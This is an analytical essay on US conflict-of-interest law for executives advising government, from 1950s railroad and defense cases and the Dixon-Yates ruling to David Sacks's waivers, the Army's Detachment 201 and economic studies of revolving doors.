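Information barriers are a common part of such plans. Suppose a company helps an agency evaluate computer systems and receives confidential prices from several manufacturers. It must agree to protect those prices and use them only for the evaluation. If the company also sells computers, it may have to keep its evaluation team apart from its sales staff, with separate files and sometimes separate managers. The barrier works best when the two groups have no need to talk to each other, and it does little to reduce the conflict of interest of a chief executive who supervises both.

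The rules address some conflicts by barring a company from related work. A company that provides overall technical direction for a new system generally may not supply the system or its main components. A company that writes the complete specifications for an existing type of product usually may not compete to supply it, at least through the first production contract. Otherwise it could write requirements that only its own product met.

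The rules make an exception for companies that develop something new, allowing them to produce it too. The developer will design around what it already knows and be ready to produce sooner than anyone else, but the rules treat this head start as unavoidable and not unfair. An agency head can also waive the rules if applying them would not serve the government's interest.

The railroad colonels of 1950 would have fared badly by these standards. Farrington's company, the Rock Island, competed with railroads he supervised, and there was no barrier between his two jobs because he did both himself. A contract could have kept the Rock Island in private hands under its own president and given the supervision of its rivals to someone else.

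### Personal stakes, know-how and influence

Contracts work well for controlling what an auditor can measure. The government can fix a fee, refuse to reimburse a suspicious expense, require competitive bids for supplies and stop a contractor from buying from its own subsidiary without approval. These terms would have helped with Bethlehem's charges in 1918. They work whether or not the contractor's executives are loyal, which is a large advantage over rules for selecting loyal people.

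An executive's own finances are harder to regulate because the standard rules mostly concern the company. A narrower set covers contractors' employees who help the government buy goods and services, and the conflict law for federal officials does not usually apply to a contractor's managers. An agency could write a contract that required senior executives to disclose or sell their shares. Without that requirement, an executive might own stock that would gain value if a technology he was developing at public expense succeeded, even if the company earned no fee for the work.

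A contract also cannot make people forget what they have learned. Crawford Greenewalt, who linked DuPont's engineers with the project's scientists, became president of the company in 1948. Two years later the government asked DuPont to build another plutonium plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company accepted another one-dollar fee and ran the plant until 1989. It did not use the government's dependence to demand a large profit, but a different company could have, because the government would have had few experienced alternatives.

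A contractor can also influence the agency that is supposed to supervise it. In 2015 the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that ran Sandia National Laboratories paid about $4.8 million to settle allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for a noncompetitive extension of its contract. No court ruled on the allegations. The law already prohibited this use of federal funds, so the settlement is partly a sign that enforcement worked, though it came several years after the lobbying.

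AT&T, which ran Sandia before Lockheed Martin, had influence that is much harder to prohibit. It took over the laboratory in 1949 through its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, and charged no fee. Earlier that year, the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department urged a settlement, arguing that a breakup would harm military work. A House antitrust subcommittee later found that AT&T had supplied those arguments. In 1956 the government settled the case and let AT&T keep Western Electric.

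## Deciding case by case: present US law and AI officials since 2025

While the Army was putting railroad presidents in uniform, other executives went to work for civilian agencies in Washington. The Defense Production Act of September 1950 gave the President broad powers over industry. It also let the government hire these executives as without-compensation employees, or WOCs, much as it had hired dollar-a-year men in the Second World War.

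Section 710 of the act also let the President exempt these executives from several conflict-of-interest laws. Section 434 of the criminal code barred an official from doing government business with a company in which he had a stake, and Section 1914 barred him from taking a private salary for his government work. Without an exemption, a steel company could not have kept paying an executive while he helped the government allocate steel.

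Regular officials did not get this help. In January 1953 the Senate would not confirm Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, as Secretary of Defense until he agreed to sell about $2.5 million of the company's stock. A General Motors executive who worked for the government without pay could have kept his stock and his company salary, but could not have negotiated contracts with the company.

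### The Celler hearings

The unpaid executives stayed after the war ended in 1953. Representative Emanuel Celler of New York, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee and its antitrust subcommittee, investigated them in 1955 and 1956. He concentrated on the Business and Defense Services Administration, part of the Commerce Department, where executives on company salaries headed many industry divisions. Secretary of Commerce Sinclair Weeks refused to hand over some of the records Celler wanted.

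In its 1956 report, the subcommittee concluded that Commerce officials often just approved decisions that industry had already made. The Truman Committee had made a similar complaint in 1942, but Donald Nelson could answer that the country was at war and needed the men at once, an argument that was much weaker in 1955.

Congress tightened section 710 in August 1955, and President Eisenhower put the new conditions into effect that November with *Executive Order 10647* (National Archives, 1955). Before appointing an unpaid executive, an agency head had to certify that he had been unable to find anyone qualified who would work full time for a government salary. Nelson had never had to show this. On policy matters, unpaid executives could only advise full-time officials.

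The order also required the agency to publish each executive's name and private employer in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The executive had to list publicly every company in which he was an officer or owned stock, including any he had left or whose stock he had sold in the previous 60 days, and update the list every six months. He did not have to give amounts, so readers could not tell how much stock he owned.

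### The Dixon-Yates contract

The most important court ruling on these conflicts is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co* (1961). It describes in unusual detail how a part-time adviser from an investment bank became involved on both sides of a deal.

In 1953 the Budget Bureau wanted private companies to build power plants that the government's Tennessee Valley Authority would otherwise have built. It took advice from Adolphe Wenzell, a vice president and director of First Boston. Wenzell came to Washington one or two days a week, and the government paid him only his travel costs and $10 a day for expenses. First Boston kept paying his salary and a yearly bonus based on the business he brought in.

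The bureau called Wenzell back in January 1954 to help with negotiations over a $100 million power plant near Memphis. Edgar Dixon, the president of a utility company, was preparing an offer, and Eugene Yates, the chairman of another, soon joined him. They would have to borrow most of the money, so the price of the electricity depended heavily on the interest rate. Wenzell asked his colleagues at First Boston to estimate the rate, gave the estimate to Dixon, and drafted a letter on First Boston stationery confirming it. The two companies made their offer to the government conditional on borrowing at that rate.

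Dixon's own lawyer was among the first to worry, pointing out in February that First Boston was the obvious choice to arrange the loans. Wenzell raised the matter with Rowland Hughes, the bureau's assistant director, who thought Wenzell was exaggerating. First Boston's lawyers told Wenzell to resign from the bureau promptly and in writing. Instead, he stopped working there in early April without ever submitting a written resignation. On April 12 he attended a meeting as a First Boston executive, and the utilities asked the bank to propose a financing plan.

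First Boston was going to take 60 percent of the financing fee and another bank the rest. First Boston later decided to charge nothing, but its chairman expected the prestige of leading a large deal to attract similar business.

The government canceled the contract in 1955 because Memphis had decided to build its own plant. It then refused to compensate the utilities' company for its costs, arguing that Wenzell's conflict of interest had made the contract unenforceable. The company won $1,867,545.56 in the Court of Claims. In January 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Its opinion built on a dissent that Stanley Reed, a retired justice, had written in the lower court, according to Open Casebook's *History of Government Ethics*.

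The Court held that Wenzell had violated section 434, even though he was unpaid and had no authority to sign anything, because he had shaped the offer on which the contract was based. His superiors' approval did not excuse him. The government did not have to prove that it had lost money, because the law was meant to keep officials away from temptation and was concerned with "what might have happened in a given situation." Chief Justice Earl Warren cited the same biblical maxim about serving two masters that McAdoo had used in 1918.

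The ruling also gave companies a reason to care about government officials' conflicts of interest. The utilities had not appointed Wenzell, but they lost nearly $1.9 million because of him. A bidder who learns that an official has a stake in the deal should now want him replaced before anyone signs.

The Court declined to consider whether the government should employ dollar-a-year men. An executive could still advise the government while his company paid him if he had an exemption from the ban on private salaries and took no part in government business that affected his company.

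### The ban on acting in one's own financial interest

Congress rewrote the conflict-of-interest laws in 1962, and section 208 of the criminal code replaced section 434. PolicyRisk's *Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest* reproduces the current text.

Section 208 applies to everyone who works for the executive branch, including temporary and unpaid officials. They commit a crime if they take part "personally and substantially" in a government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation can be enough, as it was for Wenzell, even if someone else makes the final decision.

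The official must also count certain other interests as his own, including those of his spouse, minor children, business partners and any organization where he is an officer, director or employee. An executive on loan from an AI company therefore has a conflict of interest in that company's business even if he owns none of its stock.

An organization also counts if the official is negotiating with it about a future job or already has an arrangement with it. A former employer does not count merely because the official has an unspoken hope of returning. A separate ethics regulation usually keeps new officials out of contracts and other matters involving a former employer for one year, but agencies can make exceptions, and the regulation does not cover industry-wide rules.

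Two limits narrow the ban considerably. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) explains that an official must stay out of a matter only if it would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. It must also be a "particular matter," a category that includes contracts, lawsuits and regulations aimed at one industry, such as export rules for AI chips. Broad policies that affect a large and varied group of people, such as a general tax reform, do not qualify.

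These limits are sensible, since almost every official owns something that the government's economic policy could affect. But some of the most valuable advice an executive can give is broad. An adviser who persuades the President that the government should favor private AI laboratories over public ones might help his company more than an official who steers it a single contract, and he might do so without taking part in any particular matter.

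Violations carry up to one year in prison, or five if they are willful. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement statistics, lists two for fiscal year 2026. In practice the law depends on officials asking an ethics lawyer before they act and following the advice.

### The two tests for a waiver

Under the ordinary test for a waiver, the official must first fully disclose the conflicting interest to whoever appointed him. The appointing official must then decide in writing, before the work begins, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's service. Ethics regulations list factors to weigh, including the value of the holding compared with the person's total assets, how much discretion the person will have and how sensitive the matter is.

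A second, easier test applies to special government employees who sit on advisory committees. The appointing official must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. This test allows a large conflict if the person is useful enough, and the most useful adviser on an industry may well be the one with the largest financial interest in it.

The Office of Government Ethics has issued general exemptions for small shareholdings and diversified investment funds, so an official with an ordinary retirement account rarely needs a waiver. Agencies must release individual waivers on request but can withhold confidential details.

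If these rules had applied in 1954, Hughes's casual reassurance would not have protected Wenzell. Someone would have had to write down what First Boston stood to gain and explain why it did not matter. If that person had signed a valid waiver, Wenzell could have legally continued negotiating, which no approval could have allowed under section 434. In 1962 Congress extended the ban to more kinds of decisions and, in exchange, let officials' superiors make exceptions.

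### Private pay and temporary officials

Section 209 of the criminal code, the successor to section 1914, makes it a crime for an official to accept a salary from a private source for government work, or for a company to pay one. An official may stay in a former employer's pension plan or other regular benefit plan.

The Supreme Court narrowed the ban in *Crandon v. United States* (1990). Boeing had paid five executives a total of $485,000 when they left for government jobs, to make up for some of the income they would lose. The Court held that the payments were legal because the men received them before they became government employees. A company can therefore still reward an executive for going into government if it pays him before he starts.

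Two much larger exceptions to the ban cover special government employees and anyone who serves without federal pay. The second has no time limit, so an unpaid official can work full time for the government for years on a company salary. This is essentially the dollar-a-year arrangement, but section 208 now attributes the company's interests to him, so he must stay out of government matters that affect the company or obtain a waiver.

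Special government employees can also represent private clients before the government in more situations than regular officials can, and many of them file confidential financial reports instead of public ones. Congress justified these looser rules on the grounds that these employees serve only a short time. Any day on which they do more than trivial work counts toward their limit of 130 days in any 365-day period, according to Office of Government Ethics guidance cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025).

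### Help with the tax bill

Founders and early employees can owe a lot of tax when they sell their shares, because most of the value is usually taxable profit. If officials have to sell an asset to avoid a conflict of interest, Section 1043 of the tax code allows the Office of Government Ethics to issue a certificate that lets them postpone the tax. They have 60 days to put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds, and they pay the tax when they sell those.

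Suppose an AI executive owns stock worth $100 million that cost him $10 million. In an ordinary sale, he would owe about $21 million in federal tax. With a certificate, he can reinvest the whole $100 million and earn a return on the money he would have paid in tax.

Special government employees cannot use this benefit. An executive who takes a part-time post must therefore pay the tax at once if he sells his shares, which gives him more reason than a full-time official to ask for a waiver instead. If the government wants part-time advisers to give up their holdings, Congress could extend the deferral to them.

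### Unpaid executives under the Defense Production Act today

Section 710 still allows the President to hire people of "outstanding experience and ability" without pay. The text in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* keeps most of the 1955 conditions. Unpaid executives should normally hold advisory posts. They may hold other posts only when nobody with the necessary ability will do the job full time for a salary, and even then they may advise on policy but not decide it.

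Section 710 no longer relaxes any conflict-of-interest law. President Johnson revoked Eisenhower's exemptions in 1967, and Congress removed the exemptions from the statute in 2009. An executive appointed under section 710 is now subject to section 208 like any other official. His company can still pay him, but only because section 209 separately exempts people who serve without federal pay.

Congress has also weakened the supervision of these appointments. Since 1992 the executive has reported his holdings confidentially to his agency instead of publishing a list of them, unless another law requires a public report. Personnel officials now survey the appointments every two years instead of every three months. The 2009 amendments deleted an instruction to agency heads to avoid conflicts as far as possible when assigning work. The criminal law serves most of the same purpose, but it does not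 cover broad policy advice.

The section also authorizes a reserve of executives whom the government can train in advance and call up in a national defense emergency. With such a reserve, the government could deal with many conflicts before an emergency begins, when there is time to review an executive's holdings and find somebody else to handle his company's business.

The arrangement depends on Congress renewing the act. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft stopgap spending bill. The stopgap became law on September 2 and funds the government until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate bill, which a House committee approved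 41 to 0, would renew the act until 2031.

### David Sacks and the White House waivers

The first prominent test of these rules in AI policy involved David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, whom President-elect Trump chose in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks became a special government employee and remained a partner at Craft. According to press reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited, the White House had scaled back the job because he did not want to separate himself from the firm or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

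Before he started on cryptocurrency policy, he and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which was his, according to a May 2025 letter from Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Through Craft, he kept stakes, which are hard to sell quickly, in private companies related to digital assets.

The White House gave Sacks a waiver on March 5, 2025. It covered only matters of "general applicability," meaning rules and policies for the industry as a whole, although The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* called it a blanket waiver. Sacks would still have had to stay out of any decision about whether to give a government contract to one of Craft's companies.

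The White House acknowledged in the waiver that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. It reasoned that his remaining crypto interests were too small to influence him because they made up less than 3.8 percent of his total investments.

That percentage is less reassuring when the person is very rich. If Sacks's investments were worth $1 billion, 3.8 percent would be $38 million, and a policy that doubled the value of those stakes would earn him another $38 million. Most people would find that hard to ignore. The White House could reply that such a gain matters less to a billionaire, and the ethics regulations do allow it to consider a holding's share of a person's wealth. But the regulations also list the person's discretion and the sensitivity of the matter as factors, and Sacks was the President's main adviser on an industry whose rules Congress was about to write.

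A second waiver, in June 2025, covered Sacks's AI investments, according to Loizos's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (2025). By then he had sold shares in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. He and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) noted that Craft's investments included Replit, which makes AI tools for writing software, and the military contractor Anduril.

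The 400 stakes may be less of a problem than the number suggests, because most young software companies now use AI in some way and many of them would gain little from a federal AI policy. The count also doesn't show what each stake is worth. A list of the ten largest stakes, with their values, would have been more informative to the public.

Sacks defended himself on his podcast. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, that the job had cost him a lot of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

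He did make the sales, and they went well beyond what Wenzell or the dollar-a-year men gave up. His claim about the ethics office is harder to accept as he worded it. The White House said in the March waiver that the decision was its own to make and that it had consulted the office. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier, and Warren asked whether the consultation came before or after the firing. In any case, an official needs a waiver only when his work could affect his finances.

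Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who studies government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. She thought they lacked the objective analysis that would protect the public. The comparison is partly right, since a valid waiver removes the risk of prosecution under section 208. But it does not excuse bribery, and it covers only the interests the official has disclosed.

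The strongest argument for the waivers is that recusal would have left Sacks with little to do, because a White House adviser on cryptocurrency deals almost entirely with rules for the whole industry. The government had to grant a waiver, make him sell stakes that had no ready market, or find another adviser. The ordinary waiver test does not require the White House to show that it looked for someone else, though section 710 would have.

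Some of Sacks's critics worried more about the policies he favored than about his finances. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that Sacks had pressed for, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, said that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgment, which he thought favored the technology industry at the expense of public safety. If Bannon was right, Sacks would have given the same advice even after selling all his shares.

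### Counting to 130 days

The length of Sacks's service caused a separate dispute. In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked. He would have reached 130 days on May 29 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on July 25 if he had worked only on business days. Musk, another special government employee with an AI company, had left the administration at the end of May.

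The White House said it counted only the days on which Sacks did government work, and Craft said he was dividing his weeks to stay under the limit. This could have worked, but only narrowly. A year has about 260 weekdays, so spending half of them on government work would use up about 130 days, the full allowance. That would have left no days for a weekend meeting or a morning of official email in California. Sacks did not publish a list of the days he worked, so outsiders could not check the count.

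Working more than 130 days would not automatically have made Sacks's service illegal. Under long-standing guidance, an official's status depends on the agency's estimate, at the time of appointment, of how many days he will work, and he does not lose that status mid-year for working more days than expected. The estimate must be honest, though, and the members of Congress quoted a report in which a White House colleague said Sacks had "no intention of leaving."

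If he had drawn a federal salary without this status, section 209 would have barred Craft from paying him for his government work.

In March 2026 Sacks gave up the position. AI Directory's *David Sacks leaves White House AI crypto role after SGE limit* reported that he was no longer a special government employee and linked his departure to the 130-day limit. He remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel.

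He has less authority on the panel than he would in a White House post, but the rules may also be looser. Members of such panels often serve as special government employees. If he does, the White House could use the easier waiver test, which allows a waiver when the need for his services outweighs his conflicts. If he is not a government employee, section 208 does not apply to him. Either way, he can keep advising the President on AI while working as an investor.

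### Detachment 201

The Army has brought in technology executives by a different route. In June 2025 it created a reserve unit called Detachment 201 and commissioned four executives as lieutenant colonels, a rank career officers usually take more than a decade to reach. Three more joined on June 10, 2026, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

| Member | Company or background | Joined |
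|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer of Palantir | 2025 |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer of Meta | 2025 |
| Kevin Weil | Former chief product officer of OpenAI | 2025 |
| Bob McGrew | Adviser to Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 |
| Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer of Cloudflare | 2026 |
| Sam Pullara | Chief technology officer of Sutter Hill Ventures | 2026 |
| Serkan Piantino | Former Reddit executive and co-founder of Facebook AI Research | 2026 |

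The railroad presidents of 1950 supervised their own industry full time in uniform. The members of Detachment 201 serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, and can work from home. Reserve officers on short training duty normally count as special government employees, so they can keep their company jobs and salaries.

The Army has defended the unit by saying that its members make no acquisition decisions. This is a real safeguard, and Nelson relied on a similar one when he left the signing of contracts to the Army and Navy. But it is incomplete, because section 208 also covers recommendations and advice. Wenzell had a conflict of interest even though he, too, made no acquisition decisions.

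The Army also requires members to disclose their finances and take ethics training every year, and its lawyers review each assignment. A spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlando Howard, said that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. But Military.com had reported in June 2025 that the first four members would not have to recuse themselves from all of the Defense Department's business dealings.

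The two statements are compatible. Bosworth can advise the Army on subjects that have nothing to do with Meta, and a rule barring him from every Defense Department contract would cover many in which he has no stake. But it is difficult to decide which subjects are safe. Members have discussed weapons supply chains, investment in defense industries, and strategies for autonomous systems and defenses against drones. If a member recommends better software for tracking munitions, a company that sells such software may benefit even if nobody names it.

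Sankar's position is the hardest to manage. Palantir won an $823 million Army contract for intelligence analysis, and the Pentagon later designated the company its primary AI platform. Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million. If the stock alone were worth $200 million, a 1 percent rise in the share price would earn him $2 million. Most useful advice on military AI would probably affect Palantir's business, so a recusal rule strict enough to remove the conflict would leave him few subjects to advise on.

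Much of the unit's work may also be too broad for section 208 to cover. A brainstorming session about the future of autonomous weapons is probably not a "particular matter", so a member could take part without a waiver. The Army could close this gap by publishing each member's assignments and recusals, which would let competitors and members of Congress object to specific ones. The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, has asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments break the conflict-of-interest laws. An inspector general can examine the assignments, including any that the Army's lawyers turned down.

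## Evidence on whether company ties change decisions and whether safeguards work

The Truman Committee described a subconscious bias among dollar-a-year men but could not measure it. Economists and psychologists have since looked for such bias in contract records, share prices, patent decisions and laboratory experiments. Their findings bear on whether company ties change officials' decisions, whether cutting or disclosing the ties helps, and whether strict rules drive away able people. Most of the studies concern officials who regulate companies or buy from them, not executives who run an industry for the government.

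### Do ties change decisions?

Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2018), in *The arsenal of democracy*, looked for favoritism in how the government divided $196 billion in Second World War supply contracts among the 48 states. They compared contract spending per person in each state with the state's factory employment in 1939 and its importance in the 1944 presidential election. To measure that importance, they simulated a million elections under each of 33 sets of assumptions and counted how often extra spending in the state would have changed the national winner.

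Prewar manufacturing capacity alone explained more than 60 percent of the differences in how much money states received. A state's electoral importance explained almost nothing under the most plausible assumptions. West Virginia, for example, could have swung the election but did not receive an unusual amount.

This is good evidence that the war agencies did not use contracts to win votes, but it is not much evidence about how dollar-a-year men behaved. If an official from General Motors had steered a tank order to his own company instead of a smaller Michigan firm, Michigan's total would have been the same. A preference for large companies could also look like efficiency in these figures, because large companies owned much of the prewar capacity. Rhode and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether putting executives in charge of the agencies led to self-dealing. The notable contracting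 scandals they list involved a political operative, a general and two members of Congress.

A more direct test would compare companies that lent executives to the War Production Board with similar companies that did not, but nobody appears to have published one. The Board wanted executives from the companies whose products it needed most, and those companies would have received large orders anyway. A researcher would therefore need to check whether a company's share of orders rose when its executive joined the Board and fell when he left.

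*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) used stock market data to study more recent appointments. It began with 383 people whom four presidents, from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama, had chosen for Senate-confirmed posts at the Defense Department. In 85 cases, the announcement named someone who had recently worked for a listed company or sat on one of its boards.

For each case they calculated an abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the overall market's movement does not explain. If a share normally moves in step with the market and rises 1.8 percent when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is 0.8 percent. The average abnormal return on announcement day was 0.82 percent, which would be worth $82 million to the shareholders of a $10 billion company.

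Several checks suggest that this was not a coincidence. The effect was larger for the most senior posts and for appointments that investors had not fully expected. It remained after the researchers adjusted for movements in each company's industry, so investors were not just reacting to an official who favored defense contractors in general. It disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with false appointment dates, 30 to 150 trading days before the real ones. *The value of the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser 2014), the published version of the study, added a test on close competitors and found no effect on their shares.

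The full value of an appointment may be larger than these figures, because investors often expect it. If they already thought an executive had a 60 percent chance of getting the job, the announcement would add only the remaining 40 percent of the value, so a rise of 0.8 percent would imply a full value of 2 percent. *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024) used betting odds to correct for this when executives and directors joined the first Trump cabinet and the Biden cabinet. Share prices rose strongly when an executive's odds jumped.

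A rise in a company's share price shows that investors expect it to earn more, but not why. They may expect the new official to give the company contracts it does not deserve, or to buy more from it because he knows its products are good. They may also see his appointment as a sign that the government plans to spend more on what the company makes. And investors can be wrong. To prove favoritism, a researcher would have to examine the official's decisions and show that an impartial person would have made different ones.

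Investors reacted much more strongly to the choice of Timothy Geithner as Treasury Secretary, although his ties to the companies mostly consisted of knowing their executives. In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013) examined 603 financial companies after news of his nomination leaked in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Geithner was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The researchers counted a company as connected if its executives had met him in the previous two years or shared a nonprofit board or similar tie with him. They also used a New York City headquarters as a rougher measure of connection.

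Connected companies outperformed comparable unconnected ones by about 6 percent after the first full day of trading and about 12 percent after ten days. The cost of insuring their debt against default also fell. Their shares underperformed in January, when Geithner's unpaid taxes put his confirmation in doubt, though this result is less precise. The same companies had not made unusual gains from earlier rescues, such as that of the investment bank Bear Stearns, so a general tendency to benefit from bailouts does not explain the pattern.

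The main analysis included only 12 companies connected through meetings and 8 connected through personal ties. The researchers had removed the companies whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's, because the government rescued Citigroup on the weekend between the leak and the official announcement. Some of the results weakened when they also left out the investment firm Blackstone.

Acemoglu and colleagues found no reason to suspect corruption. They also doubted that a shared Wall Street outlook could explain the result, because such an outlook should have helped connected and unconnected banks of the same size equally. They thought investors expected Geithner to rely on people he knew when he had to make quick decisions with little oversight. Goldman Sachs saw no such gain in the calmer conditions of 2006, when Henry Paulson, who had spent most of his career there, was nominated.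 Its shares fell 2.0 percent that day, while the market fell 1.6 percent.

The Geithner study suggests that rules about shares and jobs may not be enough, because they leave personal ties in place. Selling shares would not have ended Geithner's acquaintances, and Edward Deeds still had friends at Dayton Wright after he left the company in 1917.

Connections may also have helped bank executives learn about the bailouts in advance. Akin and co-authors obtained previously undisclosed records of how much bailout money each bank had requested. At banks with government connections, insiders bought more of their own bank's shares when the government later granted a larger proportion of its request. Rules about who signs the final decision would not stop this kind of leak.

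The main contrary result concerns Vice President Dick Cheney, the former chief executive of the oil services company Halliburton. In *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney*, Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012) examined how shares in companies linked to him through corporate boards reacted to events that affected his power, including his heart attacks and the disputed 2000 election. They estimated the value of the ties at zero and concluded that American institutions were keeping such connections in check.

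The two results are compatible if connections matter mainly in emergencies. Many of the ties to Cheney were also indirect. A company could count as connected because one of its directors had once sat on Halliburton's board, whereas Luechinger and Moser studied people who had worked for the companies and were joining the department that bought those companies' products.

Houston and Ferris (2015), in *Does the revolving door swing both ways?*, found that companies whose managers entered politics did not outperform the market in the long run. This finding and the gains after defense appointments can both be true. If investors judge the value of an appointment correctly on the first day, the shares would not be expected to keep outperforming afterward.

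Studies of defense contracts come closer to observing favoritism, but they disagree too. According to *The Lions Share*, when defense budgets grew, companies that lobbied received about a third more in contracts than those that did not, and companies with politically connected boards had a similar advantage. The extra money went mainly to companies less able to do the work efficiently, and through contracts that received less scrutiny. Merit does not explain that pattern well, but the data could not establish that the connections caused it.

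Wang found in *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors* that contractors with connected boards had smaller excess profits than other contractors, and suggested that the directors on those boards might be protecting the public. Both findings could be true, since a company can use its connections to win more work without charging more for it. Pentagon officials would miss this favoritism if they checked only prices.

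### Does cutting or disclosing ties help?

The best evidence on officials' decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that represent inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million patent applications with the examiners who decided them, the firms that filed them, and any firms that later hired the examiners. The office distributes applications almost at random within each technical group, so an examiner could not easily choose a favorite firm's strongest applications.

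Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. If an examiner would normally have approved 60 out of 100 similar applications, they would have approved about 68 to 71 from a future employer. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited those granted to future employers 21 to 27 percent less often.

The examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, which might have hired them but did not. Their leniency toward future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring. This pattern fits examiners trying to keep several job options open better than it fits a secret bargain with one firm.

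A severance rule would not have prevented this favoritism, because the examiners did not yet work for the firms they favored. The study therefore supports Irving Howe's objection that officials who gave up their company salaries would still expect jobs with the companies later. Several of the railroad managers whom McAdoo made resign in 1918 returned to their companies, but nobody has measured whether the prospect of returning affected their decisions.

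Supervision did not prevent the leniency either. The law requires a senior examiner to review a junior examiner's work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp. Supervisors have their own cases, and the office rewards them for their group's output. Sending back a doubtful decision takes time and lowers that output.

However, Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of bank examiners that tended not to find such capture, and a study in which law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hired its tougher lawyers. Officials can impress some employers by doing their jobs well. Leniency is a greater danger when an executive plans to return to a company his decisions affect, because people there will remember how he treated it.

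Officials who agree to trade favors for a job are easier to punish than those who favor a company in the unspoken hope that it will hire them. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, gave Boeing an inflated price on a deal for tanker aircraft and a competitor's confidential information. According to Luechinger and Moser, she did so in return for a job at Boeing. Prosecutors can use evidence of such a deal, but an examiner who is a little too generous to a possible employer may never mention a job to anyone.

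The share-price studies are limited evidence on whether safeguards work. Investors expected defense appointees' former companies to gain even though the appointees were subject to rules on recusal, divestiture and later employment. But there was no similar group of appointees without the rules, so the gains might have been much larger without them. Enforcement also varied, so the expected gains don't show that the rules would fail if officials enforced them. For example, Donald Winter, a Northrop Grumman executive who became Secretary of the Navy, received a waiver that let him take part in decisions about his former employer.

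Limits on the jobs federal employees can take after leaving government affect how they behave. Some of these limits apply only to employees whose base salary exceeds a certain amount. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusually large number earning just below that amount. This suggests that some employees kept their pay down to protect their chances of a private job. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad powers over companies.

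The researchers also estimated that removing all such limits would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs, according to *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary from Drexel University's LeBow business school. The present limits therefore seem to do a modest amount of good.

Disclosure might help if people discounted advice from someone with a conflict of interest, but it may also lead advisers to exaggerate more. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and those who had to reveal this exaggerated more than those who kept it secret.

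The researchers gave two explanations. An adviser who has admitted a conflict may feel freer to act on it because he has warned the listener. He may also exaggerate to make up for the discount he expects. If a jar contains $15, for example, an adviser who hides his conflict might say $18, and the listener might take off $1 and guess $17. An adviser who reveals it might say $23, and the listener might take off $4 and guess $19, which is less accurate despite the larger discount.

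In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated an experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a later paper by the same researchers, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore. She also found that disclosure made advisers more biased, but she found little or no evidence that it made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to the people they advise.

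Sah's earlier experiments found that disclosure reduced bias in some settings, including medicine, where professional norms put the patient first. Other researchers have found that disclosure works better when advisers have reputations to protect or listeners can punish bad advice. But listeners in those experiments could see quite clearly that an adviser had misled them. The public can learn from a list of an official's shares that he might be biased, but not which parts of his advice to distrust.

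Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to consider their reputations. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A president can create similar competition by asking several people for advice on industrial policy, but he cannot easily have rival managers run the same railroad.

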